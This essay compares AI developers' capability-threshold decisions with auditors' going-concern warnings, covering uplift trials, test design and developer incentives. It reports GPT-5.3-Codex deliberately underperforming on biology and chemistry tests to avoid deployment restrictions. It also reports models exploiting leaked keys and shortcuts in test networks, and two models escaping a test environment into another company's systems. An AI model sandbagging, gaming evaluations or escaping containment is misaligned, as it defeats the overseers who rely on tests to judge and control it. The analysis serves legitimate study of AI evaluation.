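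Google reported in November that further analysis had cleared Deep Think of the weapons alert. By then it had also rewritten its definition of the critical level. A model used to reach that level if it could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker, but now the help would have to lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro set off no weapons alert under the new definition, even though it did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory biology. Google considers the new definition better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may well be, but outsiders can't tell how much the lack of an alert was due to the model and how much to the new definition.

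### Why no one can compute an error rate

Suppose someone tried to score these decisions as Carson and colleagues scored auditors, by waiting to see whether the harm occurred. If the harm requires a capable model, then

chance of harm after an alarm = chance that the model is capable × chance that someone uses a capable model to cause the harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an excellent alarm is right about the capability 90% of the time and that 1 capable model in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. Catastrophe would then follow only 0.09% of the alarms, or about 1 in 1,100. An auditor whose warnings came true that rarely would look useless, but the low number in this example comes almost entirely from how rarely capable models lead to catastrophe, which doesn't depend on how good the tests are.

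The absence of disasters is also weak evidence. If developers released 20 models without an alarm and no catastrophe followed, the chance of catastrophe per model could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Safeguards reduce the second factor further, so there may be no harm whether an alarm was correct or false. Nobody will test which it was by releasing a model that may be dangerous without safeguards.

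Counting the capability instead of the harm avoids some of this, but someone then has to establish what the model can really do. Developers mostly do that work on models that have already set off an alarm. Google studied Deep Think further because of its alert, while a model that sets off no alarm is less likely to be studied again. False alarms are therefore more likely to be found than missed warnings, and a count of known errors would make the tests look more prone to false alarms than they are.

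### Uplift trials, later tests and records of misuse

Controlled trials are the best substitute so far. They measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it, but they are slow and expensive. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found such a trial at only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic (*Human uplift trials*, 2025).

The largest of these trials also shows how misleading quicker tests can be. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 people who had little or no training in the relevant science. Some used an ordinary search engine to plan an attack, some used the model from the start, and others planned without the model, then used it to revise their plans on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing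 who had used the model.

The researchers set two kinds of criteria in advance. The quick ones covered the model's answers, such as whether experts rated at least 10% of the sampled material as equal to the teaching of someone with a PhD. The main criterion was whether people made better plans with the model. Those plans had to be better by at least 10% of the scale, and by a statistically significant amount, for both new and revised plans.

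| | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | 69% | No |
| **Biological** | 19% | No |
| **Radiological** | 68% | Yes |
| **Nuclear** | 26% | No |

The model passed the 10% mark in all four areas, but the trial confirmed uplift in only one. If the trial is taken as the truth, an alarm based on expert ratings alone would have had a precision of 25%. Four areas and one model are far too few for a general figure, but the result casts doubt on alarms that, like several of the 2025 tests, rely on expert-level answers.

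The trial is an imperfect measure too, because nobody carried out the plans and the experts had to guess whether they would have worked. The criterion is also strict. It requires the model to help with both new and existing plans, although a real attacker needs only one kind of help. With the model's help, people improved the practical side of existing chemical plans, but this did not count because new plans showed no such gain.

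Amazon's and Anthropic's rules put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Gupta and colleagues report uplift only when they can confirm it, while Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule uplift out. With groups of 8 to 10 people, almost any result would be too uncertain to rule out much. The same data could therefore set off an alarm at Anthropic but not at Amazon, even if both companies applied their own rules correctly.

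A trial in a real laboratory tests something closer to the danger. Google considered early results from an outside randomized trial of whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro among other models, but by the time Google could use the results, it was judging Gemini 3 Pro. An older trial by the research organization RAND, which Gupta and colleagues review, found no significant difference between teams with and without a model, but it is even more out of date because it used models from the summer of 2023.

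Later tests of the same model are another check, and their results have been mixed. Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, but later cleared it. OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and some weeks later concluded that it was. Anthropic later described its decision on Claude Opus 4 as it had before, as a precaution taken because it could no longer confidently rule out the danger. The weakness of these retests is that each developer assesses its own model.

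Records of misuse are the least useful of the three. OpenAI's High threshold is about sustained, large-scale operations, not everyday abuse such as phishing or basic malware. A long list of phishing cases would show that criminals use a model, but not that the model had High capability or that the criminals would have failed without it. An empty list is just as hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have worked, the monitoring may have missed something, or nobody may have tried. These records are probably more informative for cyberattacks, which are common, than for biological weapons.

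### How tests miss a dangerous capability

Testers can measure only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, more tools or further training might raise them. Small changes can affect scores a lot. While the biosecurity organization SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering some questions after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long chain of searches. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. A tester who saw only those scores would have thought the model was safer than it was.

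Safety training can also hide an ability, because a model gets no marks for a question it refuses to answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge, so its score understated its ability. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic usually tests versions without safety training, but the finished models did better than those versions on one of the long virology tasks, so removing safety training doesn't guarantee the highest score.

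A harder problem is that capability tests work only if the model tries its best, and a model that suspects it is being tested may not. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in areas such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning was about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's correction for refusals can't catch this, because when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer, it looks as if it doesn't know the right one.

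### How tests raise false alarms

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, because the result no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. The virology questions with images are an example. Anthropic set its cut-off at the experts' average, but an earlier model that it had judged not to need ASL-3 had already passed. OpenAI used questions from the same supplier and found that even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the average human score. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of its older hacking tests had become too easy and a third was still too hard, so Google could not tell from them whether the new model was better than the last.

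Many tests are also easier than the real task they represent. OpenAI's simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond, and they have less clutter than a real company's systems. A scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds once in 16 tries, whereas a real attacker might be locked out after the first failure. Google allowed for this kind of gap in its test of AI research skills. It expected AI systems to find the tasks unusually easy because they were short and needed little background, so it set the alert threshold above the human score.

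Models sometimes get the right answer in ways the test designers did not intend. In an earlier OpenAI test, o3 scored 43% on the laboratory-procedure questions, just above the median expert's 42%, but its score fell below the expert's after OpenAI removed more of the answers that the model could have found online. In two of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex found passwords or keys that the test's logging system had exposed. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model failed one of the scenarios and passed the other as intended. Google counted two of Gemini 3 Pro's 11 successes even though they relied on unintended shortcuts, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved those challenges properly. Without them, the score would have been 9 out of 12.

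Some of these biases are deliberate. Giving a model many attempts makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but it will also produce more false alarms. No developer has shown that the errors in one direction cancel those in the other.

### Are the thresholds too vague to be wrong?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The researchers concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had kept its commitments.

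The scores need some care because they measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company follows it, and several policies have changed since. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cybersecurity thresholds "can be challenging".

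The individual tests are much less vague than the policies. Opus 4's score of 2.53, for example, was clearly below the cut-off of 2.8. The vagueness comes in when the developer decides what the scores mean for the capability threshold. In this case, a score below the cut-off contributed to an alarm. Anthropic's choice was cautious, but the same freedom would let a developer explain away a score above the cut-off.

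How easily a verdict can be proved wrong also depends on its wording. "The model has not reached the level" is a claim about the model, and one good demonstration could refute it. In cybersecurity, an outside researcher could do this legally on a test network. "We cannot rule it out" is a claim about the developer's evidence, so it remains true even if the model later turns out to be harmless. A critic could still argue that the developer should have been able to rule it out, but would need to see the tests. Anthropic and Google both withhold some details of their tests for weapons capabilities for fear of helping attackers.

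## Why do auditors hold back warnings, and what makes them issue more?

An auditor who doubts that a client will survive can make two mistakes, and either can hurt the audit firm. If the auditor warns and the company survives, the client may hire someone else next year. If the auditor says nothing and the company fails, investors may sue, a regulator may sanction the audit firm, and other clients may think less of it.

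The ratio between the auditor's own two costs predicts when a warning will come. Suppose a missed warning would cost an auditor four times as much as a false alarm. The auditor then does better to warn once the chance of failure passes one in five, because at that point four cheap mistakes balance one expensive one. If both costs double, the cut-off stays where it is. If lawsuits become harder to win and only the cost of a missed warning halves, the cut-off rises to one in three, and some companies that would have received a warning last year get a clean opinion this year. None of this requires dishonesty, since "substantial doubt" has no numerical definition. (The calculation gets harder if the warning itself changes the chance of failure.)

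### Losing the client

Companies that receive an unfavorable opinion are more likely to change auditors, and some switch before the opinion is issued. Dismissing an auditor to avoid an unfavorable opinion is called opinion shopping. Early US research concluded that it didn't work, because the new auditor's first opinion was generally no better than the old auditor's last one.

In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), Lennox argued that this was the wrong comparison. A company in steep decline might have an 80% chance of getting a bad opinion from its old auditor and a 60% chance from a new one. Most companies in this position would get a bad opinion after switching, and many would have had a clean one the year before, so switching would look useless even though it cut the risk by a quarter.

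Lennox instead used data on companies that kept their auditor and companies that changed it to predict the opinion every company would receive in each case. If opinion shopping works, companies should switch when a new auditor is likely to give a more favorable opinion than the old one, and British companies did. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then applied the method to US companies from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. The estimate relies on predicted opinions that no auditor issued, so it is much less solid than a count. It is still striking because US companies must promptly announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements with the old one.

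The dismissals that looked like opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. Managers may have waited until they had a better idea of what the auditor would write, or they may have needed time to find a more compliant auditor. A late change also leaves the new auditor less time to find problems.

Audit committees, made up of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its choice of auditor, are supposed to prevent this. Lennox found that these committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals motivated by opinion shopping, but that their independent members then left at a higher rate. Managers may have pushed them out, or they may have resigned because they did not want to be involved, but either way the company lost people who might have objected the next time. Other US research found that auditors of distressed companies issued more going-concern opinions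 when the audit committee's members were independent of management. It is hard to know how much of this difference the committees caused, because managers who plan to mislead investors are less likely to set up an independent committee.

Later research mostly agrees that opinion shopping can work, though not everywhere or in every form. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain succeeded by switching audit firms but not by switching partners within a firm. Earlier research in China had found that shopping succeeded at the partner level. A study of distressed US companies, which the trade magazine CFO described as perhaps the widest-ranging on the subject, found that shopping helped managers at investors' expense.

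A company can also expect a better opinion from a new auditor because that auditor will understand the company better. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm. Their going-concern opinions improved, but the researchers thought the companies were mainly trying to bring out better information, often by moving to larger offices with relevant expertise. A better opinion after a switch is therefore weak evidence of abuse unless someone also checks whether the opinion was right.

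The strength of a client's threat to leave depends on which other auditors it could hire. *Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going-Concern Decisions* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 1997) finds, in a game-theoretic model, that clients are more willing to switch when auditors are likely to disagree. Competition probably strengthens the threat, because a company with twenty auditors to choose from is more likely than a company with two to find one who disagrees.

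Belgium gave auditors less room to disagree by moving its going-concern standard from discretion toward rules. In principle, a client gains less by switching auditors if the new one has to apply the same test. But a rule can cover only the warning signs its drafters thought of, and much of what auditors add to a statistical model seems to come from what they see inside the company.

### Fees, former colleagues and long relationships

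The evidence that large fees discourage auditors from issuing warnings is mixed, and studies often find no effect. Blay, Moon and Paterson (2016), in *There's No Place Like Home*, found that smaller US audit firms were less likely to warn clients who paid them a lot for other services relative to the audit. In Norway, where auditors of private companies face little risk of a lawsuit, researchers found no link between unusually high fees and going-concern opinions.

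One reason may be that a failing company is a poor source of future income, as Blay and colleagues point out, so an auditor gains little by staying silent to keep it as a client. Fees are also hard to interpret because troubled companies take longer to audit and so pay more. High fees and warnings can therefore appear together even if fees make auditors less willing to warn.

The pattern is clearer for personal ties. In the review by Carson and colleagues cited earlier, companies whose executives used to work for the audit firm are more likely to receive clean opinions. Auditors may trust former colleagues too readily, but former auditors may also keep better accounts.

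*Auditor Tenure and Going Concern Opinions for Bankrupt Clients* (Read and Yezegel, 2016) examined 401 listed US companies that went bankrupt from 2002 to 2008 and found no support for regulators' worry that auditors grow too close to clients over many years. At the four biggest audit firms, the length of the relationship made no significant difference to missed warnings. Smaller firms missed more warnings in the early years of a relationship. This may be because auditors were anxious to keep a newly won client, or because they didn't know the company well yet.

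### Fear of causing the failure

Some auditors hold back because they expect the warning to do damage. Interview research from the 1980s found audit partners who believed this and knew of companies they thought a going-concern opinion had helped push into bankruptcy. This belief can change what auditors do even if it is wrong. An auditor may want to spare the client's employees and creditors, and may also want to keep the fees, which stop if the client fails.

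In Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003), *Going-concern judgments*, participants played a game based on the earlier model. The auditor gave the client a forecast of whether the business would survive and said which opinion to expect, and the client could then switch to another auditor. The researchers varied whether a warning could itself cause the business to fail, and how accurate the auditor's forecast was.

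When warnings could be self-fulfilling, auditors issued fewer of them and clients switched auditors more often. Clients switched more when forecasts were inaccurate, particularly if warnings could be self-fulfilling, perhaps because a second auditor was then more likely to reach a different view. Contrary to the model's prediction, participants acting as auditors did not issue more clean opinions when their forecasts were poor.

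If a warning destroys some companies that would otherwise survive, an auditor who cares about the outcome has a reason to give fewer warnings, so not all of this reluctance should be read as bias. The experiment also can't show how much the self-fulfilling effect matters in practice, because the researchers built it into the game.

Fear that a warning will cause the failure it predicts can also change how auditors read the evidence. In *La hipótesis de la profecia autocumplida en la evaluación de la evidencia*, Guiral Contreras and Gonzalo Angulo (2008) gave Spanish auditors evidence for and against the survival of a fictitious company. Auditors who strongly believed that warnings are self-fulfilling gave more weight to the evidence that the company would survive, while those without that belief gave more weight to the evidence against it.

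A later laboratory experiment also varied the order of the evidence and whether auditors were asked about survival or failure. Again, auditors who expected a stronger self-fulfilling effect responded more to reassuring evidence and were less inclined to give more weight to bad news. Neither experiment assigned auditors their beliefs, so general optimism could explain part of the pattern.

This kind of reluctance is hard for inspectors to detect, because an auditor who gives extra weight to a company's rescue plan may sincerely conclude that no substantial doubt remains. Experience may reduce the reluctance. In *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?*, a laboratory experiment with European auditors, those with more experience of going-concern work were less afraid that a warning would itself cause the company to fail.

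### Lawsuits and scandals in the United States

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 reduced auditors' legal risk from failing to warn of a bankruptcy. It made fraud cases over a company's accounts harder for investors to bring, and in most cases it limited an auditor's damages to the auditor's own share of the blame. Auditors warned of 59% of bankruptcies before the reform and 45% after it.

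A change in the kind of company that went bankrupt could have caused some of that drop. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (2002) avoids this problem by studying 1,871 companies in financial distress, whether or not they later failed. With size, level of distress and loan defaults controlled for, auditors were less likely to issue warnings in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and even less likely in 1999–2000.

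The 1995 law may not explain all of the second decline, because it was already in force by 1996. Auditors may have needed several years to learn how much safer it had made them. They may also have relaxed for other reasons during the boom of the late 1990s.

Warnings became common again after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The scandal destroyed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following summer. *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) examined 226 distressed companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. The share that had received a prior warning from their auditors rose from 40% before December 2001 to 70% afterward. The US recession had ended by then, so a worsening economy is an unlikely explanation.

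*Auditor Conservatism after Enron* examined 565 bankruptcies from 2000 to 2008 and found that the share with a prior warning jumped in 2002–03, then fell back to its level before Enron. Sarbanes-Oxley remained in force throughout the decline. If the act's permanent requirements had caused most of the jump, more of the increase should have lasted, so the publicity and the fate of Arthur Andersen probably caused much of it.

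Auditors again became more likely to warn after the global financial crisis began, according to *The Global Financial Crisis*, which covers bankruptcies from 2004 to 2010. Regulators and the business press were complaining at the time that auditors had given too little warning. The researchers allowed for other influences on the opinions, but a crisis also makes failures easier to predict, and that effect is hard to remove completely.

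### Sanctions in Sweden

In Sweden, investors rarely sue auditors, so an auditor's main risk in failing to issue a warning is a disciplinary sanction. The Swedish audit regulator issued only one sanction over going-concern reporting from 2004 to 2008, then 37 from 2009 to 2013. Its total number of sanctions stayed roughly level, so its priorities had changed more than its general strictness. All of the going-concern sanctions were for missing warnings, so the regulator had made it riskier for auditors to omit a warning but no riskier to issue an unnecessary one.

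The sanctions ranged from a reprimand to the loss of the auditor's license, and did not include fines at the time. All but two of the 37 were more serious than a reprimand. Separate research on Swedish sanctions in general found that auditors at the four biggest firms earned less after receiving one, but found no significant loss of clients.

Researchers compared 7,143 private Swedish companies that went bankrupt with 7,143 survivors that had nearly the same estimated risk of bankruptcy. Auditors had warned of 14.7% of the bankruptcies in 2006, 21.5% in 2009 and 36% in 2013. After allowing for the companies' finances and the financial crisis, the researchers estimated that this share was about 8 percentage points higher from 2009 onward than before. The share of survivors that received warnings also rose, by about 1.6 points.

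The sanctions may not be the only reason the hit rate rose. Sweden had introduced its going-concern standard only in 2004, when the rate was 9.5%, and the rate was already rising before the regulator changed its approach. Auditors may simply have been getting used to the standard. At first, some made vague remarks instead of giving a warning, saying that the company's future depended on some event or that it was hard to tell whether losses would end in time. The US ban on conditional phrasing is meant to prevent such evasion.

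The warning rate at the four biggest firms rose from 21% of bankruptcies to 34%. Outside the top seven firms, it rose from 11% to 21%, a smaller gain in percentage points but a larger one in proportion. The big firms may have had more reputation to lose. Auditors at two large firms also described meetings in which colleagues reviewed disciplinary cases and adjusted their procedures, so a sanction against one auditor could affect many others.

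Another Swedish reform shows how the risk of losing a client can make sanctions less effective. From November 2010, the smallest companies no longer needed an audit. The increase in sanctions did less to reduce missed warnings among companies that could drop the audit than among those that had to keep it. Clients in the first group could leave their auditor without having to find a more agreeable one.

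### Were the extra warnings any good?

Researchers often treat a greater willingness to warn as a sign that an auditor is better or more independent. This inference is sound only if the extra warnings go to companies that deserve them.

The Swedish warnings pass this test fairly well. Among 10,000 companies as weak as those in the Swedish comparison, with 5% failing, the researchers' estimates imply that the period of tougher sanctions would add about 40 correct warnings and 150 false alarms. These extra warnings were 4.9 times as common among failing companies as among survivors, compared with 4.3 times for all the Swedish warnings from 2004 to 2013. On these figures, auditors caught more of the failures without getting worse at telling failing companies from survivors.

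The warnings also improved a statistical model's predictions slightly more from 2009 than before. When comparing a company that failed with one that survived, the model rated the failing company as riskier 72.2% of the time before 2009, and 72.9% when the auditor's opinion was added. From 2009, adding the opinion raised the rate from 77.9% to 79.0%. Both gains are small, and something other than the sanctions may have made the later one larger.

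An earlier US change had no visible effect on precision. SAS No. 59, a standard issued in 1988, required auditors to assess in every audit whether there was substantial doubt about the client's survival. In *A Note on Going-Concern Modified Audit Reports and Subsequent Bankruptcies*, Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (1998) compared companies that received their first warning before the standard with those that received it after. After controlling for size and financial distress, the two groups went bankrupt at about the same rate, whether measured over one year or two.

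Blay and colleagues found a less welcome increase in warnings. They interviewed partners and managers at a range of US audit firms. Nearly all knew about going-concern opinions that other companies in their area had received, and those at smaller firms more often considered these opinions relevant to their own decisions. The researchers then sorted distressed companies audited by smaller firms by how often auditors in the same state had issued first-time warnings the year before. The counts below compare the lowest and highest quarters of that ranking. The numbers of correct warnings are calculated from the published error rates.

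| | Low-warning states | High-warning states |
|---|---|---|
| **Company-years** | 1,129 | 2,202 |
| **First-time warnings** | 110 | 306 |
| **Bankruptcies within a year** | 20 | 28 |
| **Bankruptcies with a warning** | 10 | 14 |
| **Share of warnings that were false alarms** | 90.9% | 95.4% |

Auditors in the high-warning states warned 13.9% of these clients, against 9.7% in the low-warning states, yet both groups warned exactly half of the clients that went bankrupt. Of the clients warned, 4.6% went bankrupt in the high-warning states, against 9.1% in the low-warning states. Part of that gap arises because bankruptcies were rarer overall in the high-warning states (1.3% against 1.8%). If the overall bankruptcy rates had been equal, about 6.3% of warned clients in the high-warning states would have gone bankrupt, still below the 9.1% in the low-warning states.

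These figures are imprecise because there were so few bankruptcies, and the difference in false alarms falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among companies with share-price data, the difference was larger and clearly significant, at 95.5% against 78.3%. Blay and colleagues also tracked states over time and found that when warnings became more common in a state, false alarms rose the following year. Missed warnings seemed to rise too, but that result is based on only 31 observations, and the researchers caution against generalizing from it.

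Local economic trouble, which would justify more warnings, does not seem to explain the effect. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for unemployment, wages, output and the local risk of lawsuits, and it did not appear among the four biggest firms, which work in the same states. Blay and colleagues think that auditors at smaller firms probably give too much weight to nearby cases because those cases come to mind easily. Earlier research found that auditors also became more likely to warn after reading negative press coverage that repeated what they already knew.

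## What do AI developers gain or lose by declaring a threshold crossed?

An auditor uses a regulator's standard to assess a company that other people run. An AI developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and pays for the response, and it can also rewrite the threshold.

A developer bears only part of the harm from a missed warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm would cost it $50 million in delay, while a missed warning would cause $20 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. By the same arithmetic as for the auditor, the developer is better off warning once the chance that the model is dangerous passes 20%. If it counted everyone's losses, it would warn at about 0.25%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the gap between these two thresholds will be wide whenever most of the damage falls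 on outsiders.

### What a declaration costs

Delay is the best-documented loss. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The possibility that Astra was Critical was only one reason. In July, two other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so some of the delay would probably have happened without any threshold.

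Safeguards also use computing power and inconvenience customers. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, though the figure varied a lot between tasks. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. It also limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. These restrictions presumably lose the company some revenue. Crossing a lower threshold can cost much less. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at "reasonable costs".

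Developers fear losing ground to rivals, but actual losses are harder to document. OpenAI has argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of its proposal for common rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial". Any estimate of how much business would move to a competitor in six weeks is conjecture.

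The one recent case suggests that investors may not object to delay. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence because it covers a single morning, and weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have moved the price. Amodei also presented the delay as a proactive choice, and investors may have reacted differently to a forced stop.

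The fear that declaring a threshold crossed increases a developer's liability is mostly conjecture. A developer that declares a model dangerous, releases it and later sees it used in an attack has put in writing that it knew of the danger. A declaration can also bring duties under the developer's own policy, and critics can then accuse it of neglecting them, as they did with OpenAI within days of its first High classification in cybersecurity.

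### What a declaration can bring

Staying silent about a crossed threshold also carries legal risk. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. Penalties can reach millions of dollars, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. A developer that hid a clear test result would therefore risk penalties as well as embarrassment. The legal risk is smaller when the result is unclear, because the developer writes the framework and decides what the result means.

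A reputation for caution can help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, and his account concerns responsible practices in general. A threshold declaration could plausibly have the same effect, but he gives no example of one.

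Developers also hope to influence regulation. Anthropic had planned to use evidence that a threshold had been crossed to persuade governments and other companies to act, though it later wrote that this had mostly not worked. This influence need not favor stricter rules. When a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked in October 2026, safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's warnings about its own models may have gained the bill a better hearing, but this is conjecture.

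### Do developers exaggerate the danger to advertise?

Declaring a threshold crossed may help a developer sell a model, since a model too dangerous to release without restrictions can sound like one worth paying for. The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex fits this concern fairly well. Altman's announcement left out the doubts that OpenAI had expressed in the system card. OpenAI was also using the launch to try to regain the lead in AI programming tools, so the public heard the warning together with the sales pitch.

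The charge fits the Astra decision less well. Pausing training and turning away legitimate users is an expensive way to advertise. There was also concrete evidence, including working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI's critics in 2026 mostly complained that it had declared too little or failed to act on what it had declared, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it raises false alarms.

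A developer's incentive to declare a threshold crossed probably depends on the level. A developer that declares High can release the model as soon as it has suitable safeguards, and OpenAI declared High for GPT-5.3-Codex when it released the model. The publicity may well be worth more than the safeguards cost. At Critical, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a declaration can delay the product. A company that considered only its own interest would therefore declare High readily but put off declaring Critical.

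The record is too short to test this properly. Astra is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, when the announcement could still hurt the company. It cited transparency toward the public and security experts. But it made the formal declaration on 1 September, when most of the delay was over. It had restarted its largest paused training run four days earlier, and it announced alongside the declaration that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

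Precautionary declarations like these are good evidence that developers do not simply stay silent about problems. A developer determined to hide its problems would not volunteer a warning about a model it could not prove was dangerous. But outsiders see only the warnings that developers issue, so they cannot tell from four public warnings whether developers had doubts about four models or ten.

### Avoiding a warning without lying

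A developer can reduce the number of warnings by changing what counts as dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a threshold that automatically required stronger safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic had concluded that the level of this ability it first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. No persuasion test result can now lead to a High or Critical classification. Google's rewritten weapons threshold, described earlier, had a similar effect on the comparison between Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro.

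All three companies had respectable reasons. Thresholds written before anyone has seen the models will sometimes be wrong, and a developer that never corrected them would raise pointless alarms. But outsiders can find it hard to tell a correction from an evasion, because both can have the same wording. Timing helps, since a revision made long before a model comes near the threshold is less suspicious than one made after the test results are in.

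A simpler way to put off declaring a threshold crossed is to test less often. Anthropic's October 2024 revision let a model accumulate six months' worth of later improvements before a new full assessment, up from three, though a fourfold increase in effective compute would still trigger one sooner. Anthropic said the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. The longer interval may be right, because a good test takes time, but a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for up to three more months. OpenAI's framework covers updates and smaller copies of a model only in certain cases, such as when they are unexpectedly much more capable, and its Safety Advisory Group decides the doubtful ones. OpenAI therefore tests whether such a model has improved only after someone suspects that it has.

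Developers have the most discretion when test results are ambiguous. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers test scores but also makes a "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude without further study that the model does not have High capability. Anthropic's 2024 policy revision replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

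The last method leaves the warning in place and weakens the response. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause for the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own, but only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this;
- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
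- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is accurate, though the conditions make the clause narrower than it sounds. The last condition is the weakest, because OpenAI could satisfy it with very few safeguards if the competitor has almost none.

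Anthropic's competitor clauses set out when it will delay, rather than when it may relax. One applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other only if every comparable competitor has strong safety measures, so neither applies in a close race with even one careless company. If Anthropic decides to go ahead mainly because others are adding to the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the Risk Report. This is a real check, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

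### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with the weaker delay clauses described above, a set of public safety goals and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic wrote that the goals were not "hard commitments", but that it would openly grade its progress on them.

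The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time such trials finished. It had added safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

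Anthropic's second reason was political. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had little federal support in the United States. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

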